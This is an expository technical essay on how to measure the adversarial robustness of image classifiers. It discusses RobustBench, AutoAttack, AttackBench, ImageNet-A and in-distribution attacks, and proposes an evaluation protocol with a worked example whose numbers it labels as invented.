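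A majority vote among several models would help if their mistakes were independent. Reznik and colleagues' 17 robust models agreed with each other no more often than with people (67.2% against 67.3%), so a majority vote would probably be more accurate than any single model on those pictures. Voting is less reliable against attacks that transfer between classifiers, because most of the models can then make the same mistake. Robust models also tend to keep the original label when the true class has changed. On the MNIST digits that people relabelled at a perturbation bound of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network would not have confirmed any of the new labels.

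## Measuring robustness when attacks can be in distribution

A model's robustness score depends on which changes the attacker may make, how long the search runs and who checks the labels. The usual benchmark allows only small pixel changes, so its scores are easy to compare but don't cover camera searches, latent attacks or diffusion attacks.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It has four such rankings: CIFAR-10 at 8/255 per pixel value, CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean length of 0.5, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) at 8/255, and ImageNet at 4/255. AutoAttack runs four attacks:

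1. Projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes, on the usual training loss.
2. The same method on a loss that compares the class scores with one another, and that stays the same if a network multiplies all its scores by a constant.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
4. Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's outputs.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that uses the same settings for every model, so evaluators can't weaken it by tuning it badly. The paper reports that some of the attacks fail dramatically on certain classifiers, but at least one of the four always works well.

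RobustBench doesn't accept classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation for each answer. The ban on randomness rules out purifiers such as DiffPure. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack evaluates such defences reliably. Even among the accepted models, AutoAttack can miss errors. For the k-winners-take-all defence, the original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy and AutoAttack measured 18.50%, but 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered this to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if running Square Attack after the gradient attacks lowers accuracy by more than 0.2%, because a random search should not find errors that working gradient attacks miss.

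Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the top model in each ranking and compares its accuracy on untouched images with that of the best ordinarily trained model:

| Ranking | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on untouched images | Best ordinary model, untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
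| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

In RobustBench's table from late 2020, the top CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 was 65.87%, so the record has since risen by about nine points. The newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a step that developers add to a network after adversarial training. It blocks small variations of each internal feature around the feature's average (*MeanSparse*, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead names a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as the leader on CIFAR-10 and one by Xu as the leader on ImageNet. These have the same architectures as Bunzel's leaders, so Bunzel's are probably the same networks with MeanSparse added. Blocking small variations can also leave an attacker with less gradient to follow, so the extra attacks that RobustBench invites from outsiders are especially important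 for checking the MeanSparse scores.

### What a score allows one to claim

On the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, a robust accuracy of 75.28% means that the top model failed on 2,472. It misclassified about 640 without any attack, and AutoAttack found a change of at most 8/255 that made it misclassify about 1,830 more. AutoAttack found no such change for the other 7,528 images.

This score supports the claim that the model's true robust accuracy on these images, at this bound, is at most 75.28%. For new images from the same source, sampling error adds a margin of about 0.9 points either way. The score does not measure robustness to larger changes, even those that keep the image within the data distribution.

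Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use, because its attacks may not represent all realistic ones. The benchmark measures progress on one well-defined problem, and most misuse comes from quoting a score without its perturbation bound.

### Criticism from within norm-bounded evaluation

Some researchers accept norm bounds but doubt how evaluators use them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports on AttackBench, which ran 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on computation. AttackBench combines the best result of any attack on each image and scores each attack by how close it comes to this combined result, with a maximum of 100%. The step-size-adjusting version of projected gradient descent that AutoAttack uses scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library's implementation and 26% in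 another's. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. An evaluator who used the weaker implementation would overestimate a model's robustness without noticing.

This problem is probably worse for attacks that stay in distribution, because fewer people have compared implementations. The conflicting results for NatADiff may be one example.

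Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise AutoAttack for testing at only one bound. Their attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every bound. They built ensembles of these attacks by repeatedly giving computation to whichever attack gained most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also built its ensembles automatically, but for a fixed bound.

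They built the ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The table compares them with AutoAttack at its usual bounds, with 12,000 queries per image:

| Limit on | Models where the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Mean reduction in robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length ($L_2$) | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| sum of changes ($L_1$) | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
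| largest change ($L_\infty$) | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

At the usual $L_\infty$ bounds, AutoAttack is about as strong as the new ensemble, so its scores there are fairly trustworthy for the models it can be run on. The ranking is less reliable. On CIFAR-10, varying the $L_2$ bound moved 17 of the 20 models by at least five places. One CIFAR-10 model trained against $L_\infty$ attacks kept 66.5% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 but only 7.8% at an $L_1$ bound of 12. A model trained against $L_1$ attacks kept 35.7% and 51.7% under the same two bounds. A single score therefore can't rank these two models, even though both attacks stay within norm bounds.

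Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, report that a much simpler attack can break models that withstand AutoAttack. They compute a perturbation with the single-step fast gradient sign method and slightly transform it before adding it to the image.

The meaning of this result depends on the size of the transformed change. Shifting a pattern sideways doesn't increase its largest pixel value, so the shifted change should still lie within the $L_\infty$ ball that AutoAttack searched. Any new error there would be one that AutoAttack missed. Scionis and colleagues found almost no such errors with a search that used more computation, so a large drop in accuracy within the usual bound would be surprising. If the transformed changes exceeded the bound, the result would be another case of robustness failing outside the ball. Either way,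 withstanding AutoAttack doesn't guarantee protection against all small changes.

### Why random tests miss rare errors

Suppose that a classifier has passed 10,000 random tests without a failure. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the tests can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

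With $n = 10{,}000$, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering it to 3 in a million would require collecting and labeling a million images and finding no failures.

A search can find such errors much faster. In the earlier example of a latent code with 100 entries, suppose the classifier fails on 3 in 10,000 random images. An attacker who may change each entry by 0.3 can then reach an error from a third of the images the classifier gets right. Ten searches from random images would find at least one error with a probability of about 98%, compared with 0.3% for ten random tests.

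The search doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. The squaring network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on a million points would practically never fail unless someone attacked it. But a low error rate doesn't protect against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. An evaluation needs both the error rate and the attack success rate, because they apply to different users.

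The calculation also assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the images the model receives in use. A change of camera or season can invalidate the limit of 3 in 10,000 even if there is no attacker.

### Tests made of natural photographs

ImageNet-A is a set of unmodified photographs that ordinary classifiers find hard. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes how its creators built it:

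1. They downloaded many images for each class from the websites iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo.
2. They removed every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly.
3. They also removed images for which a ResNet-50 gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) adds that they manually removed images with several objects. They ended up with 7,500 photographs in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

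The photographs are real, but they aren't in-distribution adversarial examples for a model trained on ImageNet. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) states that they come from a different distribution from ImageNet's training images. The creators had to look elsewhere because ImageNet's own test set is so small that the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no images.

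ImageNet-A also isn't an attack on the model being tested. Its photographs were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and another model may fail on different ones. If two models each failed on 1% of photographs but never on the same ones, a set of the first model's failures would give the second a perfect score. In practice, the photographs in ImageNet-A also fool many models that weren't used to select them, so the set reveals weaknesses that models share. But it can't reveal a weakness that only the tested model has, which is what an attacker would look for.

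The filtering also distorts comparisons. ResNet-50 scores about zero because the creators removed every image it got right, including those that other models would have got wrong. A model that is no better on photographs in general will therefore score higher than ResNet-50 if it makes somewhat different mistakes. Developers can also tune their models to a fixed set once it is public. ObjectNet, a test set of photographs whose backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints its creators controlled, covers more deliberate variation, but it is also a fixed set and has the same limits.

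*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which people would attack models that classify images as a bird or a bicycle. Attackers could submit any image that unambiguously showed one of the two, no matter how it was made. A model could abstain on an adversarial image by giving a low-confidence answer, but a single confident error was enough to break its defence.

The organisers planned a warm-up against fixed attacks. In the main contest, they would "stake" promising defences every few weeks and pay a small prize to the first team that broke one. No results from the main contest seem to have been published, so no defence is known to have survived it.

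The rules avoid the weakness of a fixed set by letting attackers study the model they attack. But a team could win with a drawing of a bicycle unlike any training image, so a broken defence might have no in-distribution errors. A single confident error also breaks a model, however rare such errors are, so the contest can't distinguish a model that fails on one image in a billion from one that fails on one in a hundred.

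### An evaluation protocol

The results so far suggest the following protocol, which combines random testing with a search:

1. State the data distribution and how to check whether an input belongs to it. With a renderer, compare the scene's settings with the permitted ranges. With a generative model, also report the classifier's accuracy on images that the model has reconstructed without an attack, so that blur doesn't count as a successful attack.
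2. Measure the error rate on fresh random inputs and give its margin of error.
3. Run a search from correctly classified inputs. Report the attack rate together with the permitted distance and the number of queries, preferably for several budgets.
4. Spend the same number of queries on random draws from the same neighbourhood.
5. Show people the misclassified images, mixed with unaltered ones and with a "can't tell" option, and count only the errors whose label they confirm. If the search can change the true class, have them check a sample of the failed attacks too.
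6. Repeat the search from scratch for each model, after confirming that the code finds errors in a model known to have them.
7. Keep some types of attack out of training and tuning, as ImageNet-UA does, and report their results separately.

Without the random draws in step 4, we can't tell whether a search was necessary. Random tries did far worse than gradient search in Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison, but random views might have done nearly as well as Madan and colleagues' camera search.

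### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented. A factory uses a camera and a classifier to sort parts into 20 types. The classifier was adversarially trained at 4/255 and has 70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The evaluators use a renderer with 12 camera and lighting settings, each limited to the range found in the factory.

The classifier makes 100 errors on 20,000 random scenes, an error rate of 0.5% with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. The evaluators then draw 1,000 new scenes, and the classifier labels 995 correctly. Starting from each of these 995 scenes, a search may render up to 500 images and move each camera setting by at most 5% of its range. The search finds errors starting from 398 of the scenes, while random draws with the same limits find errors starting from 100.

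The evaluators show people all 498 misclassified images, along with 400 untouched ones, to exclude views in which nobody could recognise the part. People fail to name the part in 40 of the 398 images from the search and 10 of the 100 from the random draws, which leaves 358 and 90 errors. The attack rates are 36% for the search and 9% for random draws. Most of the errors occur at views that an ordinary photographer would seldom take, but an attacker can find such views from more than a third of the scenes.

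The developers then train the classifier against the camera search. They have no access to a separate search over the light settings.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Original classifier | After training against camera search |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on random scenes | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Random draws near each scene | 9% | 4% |
| New camera search | 36% | 12% |
| The 358 old errors, shown again | 100% | 5% |
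| Search over lights, held out | 30% | 27% |

If the evaluators had retested only the 358 old images, the new classifier would have seemed almost fixed. A new search still succeeds from 12% of the scenes because it looks for the new classifier's own errors. The held-out search shows that the improvement barely extends to lighting.

The evaluators can now say that, on scenes from this renderer, the new classifier fails on about 0.4% of random images. For about 12% of the scenes it classifies correctly, a camera search of 500 images per scene finds a recognisable part that it misclassifies. The evaluators should also report the 70% under AutoAttack, which concerns a different kind of change.

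### Objections

People who run benchmarks will object first to the time these tests take. In the example, the camera search needs at most about 500,000 images, which takes less than 14 hours at ten images per second. If five people spend five seconds on each of the 898 images, labelling takes a little over six hours of their combined time. The number of queries isn't unusual, since AutoAttack used up to 6,691 per image on the 13 held-out models that Scionis and colleagues tested at the usual $L_\infty$ bounds. Diffusion attacks take longer. At NatADiff's 103 seconds per image, 1,000 images take more than a day on one machine, and a full comparison of many models may be impractical.

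Evaluators can save computation by stopping early. Scionis and colleagues point out that a longer search can only make a model look less robust. So if a new model has a higher attack rate after 100 images per scene than an established one has after 500, the new model is worse on this test, however the rest of its search turns out. This works only if both models are tested on the same starting scenes and the longer search extends the shorter one.

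A more serious objection is that attack rates from different papers can't be compared, because they depend on the distribution, the permitted distance, the budget and the attacker's skill. RobustBench avoids this problem by using a single fixed test, which is a large part of why it succeeded. A new benchmark could do the same by publishing its starting inputs, ranges, budgets, search code and instructions for labellers. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached beside AutoAttack's result. If a benchmark of in-distribution attacks did this too, a search designed for one model could lower that model's score while the standard results stayed comparable.

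Another objection, which can't be fully answered, is that there is no agreed distribution for natural photographs. A renderer gives a distribution that everyone can check, but a model's attack rate on rendered chairs may be a poor guide to its attack rate on photographed ones. For photographs, evaluators can still report attacks as natural-looking rather than in-distribution, and describe the generator and its faults. The 8/255 perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 was also a convention, and it has been useful because researchers stated it openly.

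Norm bounds have advantages that the alternatives lack. At the usual sizes, they mostly preserve an image's true label without a human check, although the true label of some CIFAR-10 images can change within 8/255. They allow mathematical guarantees, and researchers have spent years developing attacks within them. Croce and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on new test images from other sources. A model that fails under an invisible pixel change has a real defect, regardless of how well it handles unusual camera angles.

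These are good reasons to keep the norm-bounded score, especially for comparing training methods, but it can't replace a search for adversarial examples within the distribution. Testing Lin and colleagues' pixel-trained model only on pixel attacks would have missed its weakness to latent attacks.
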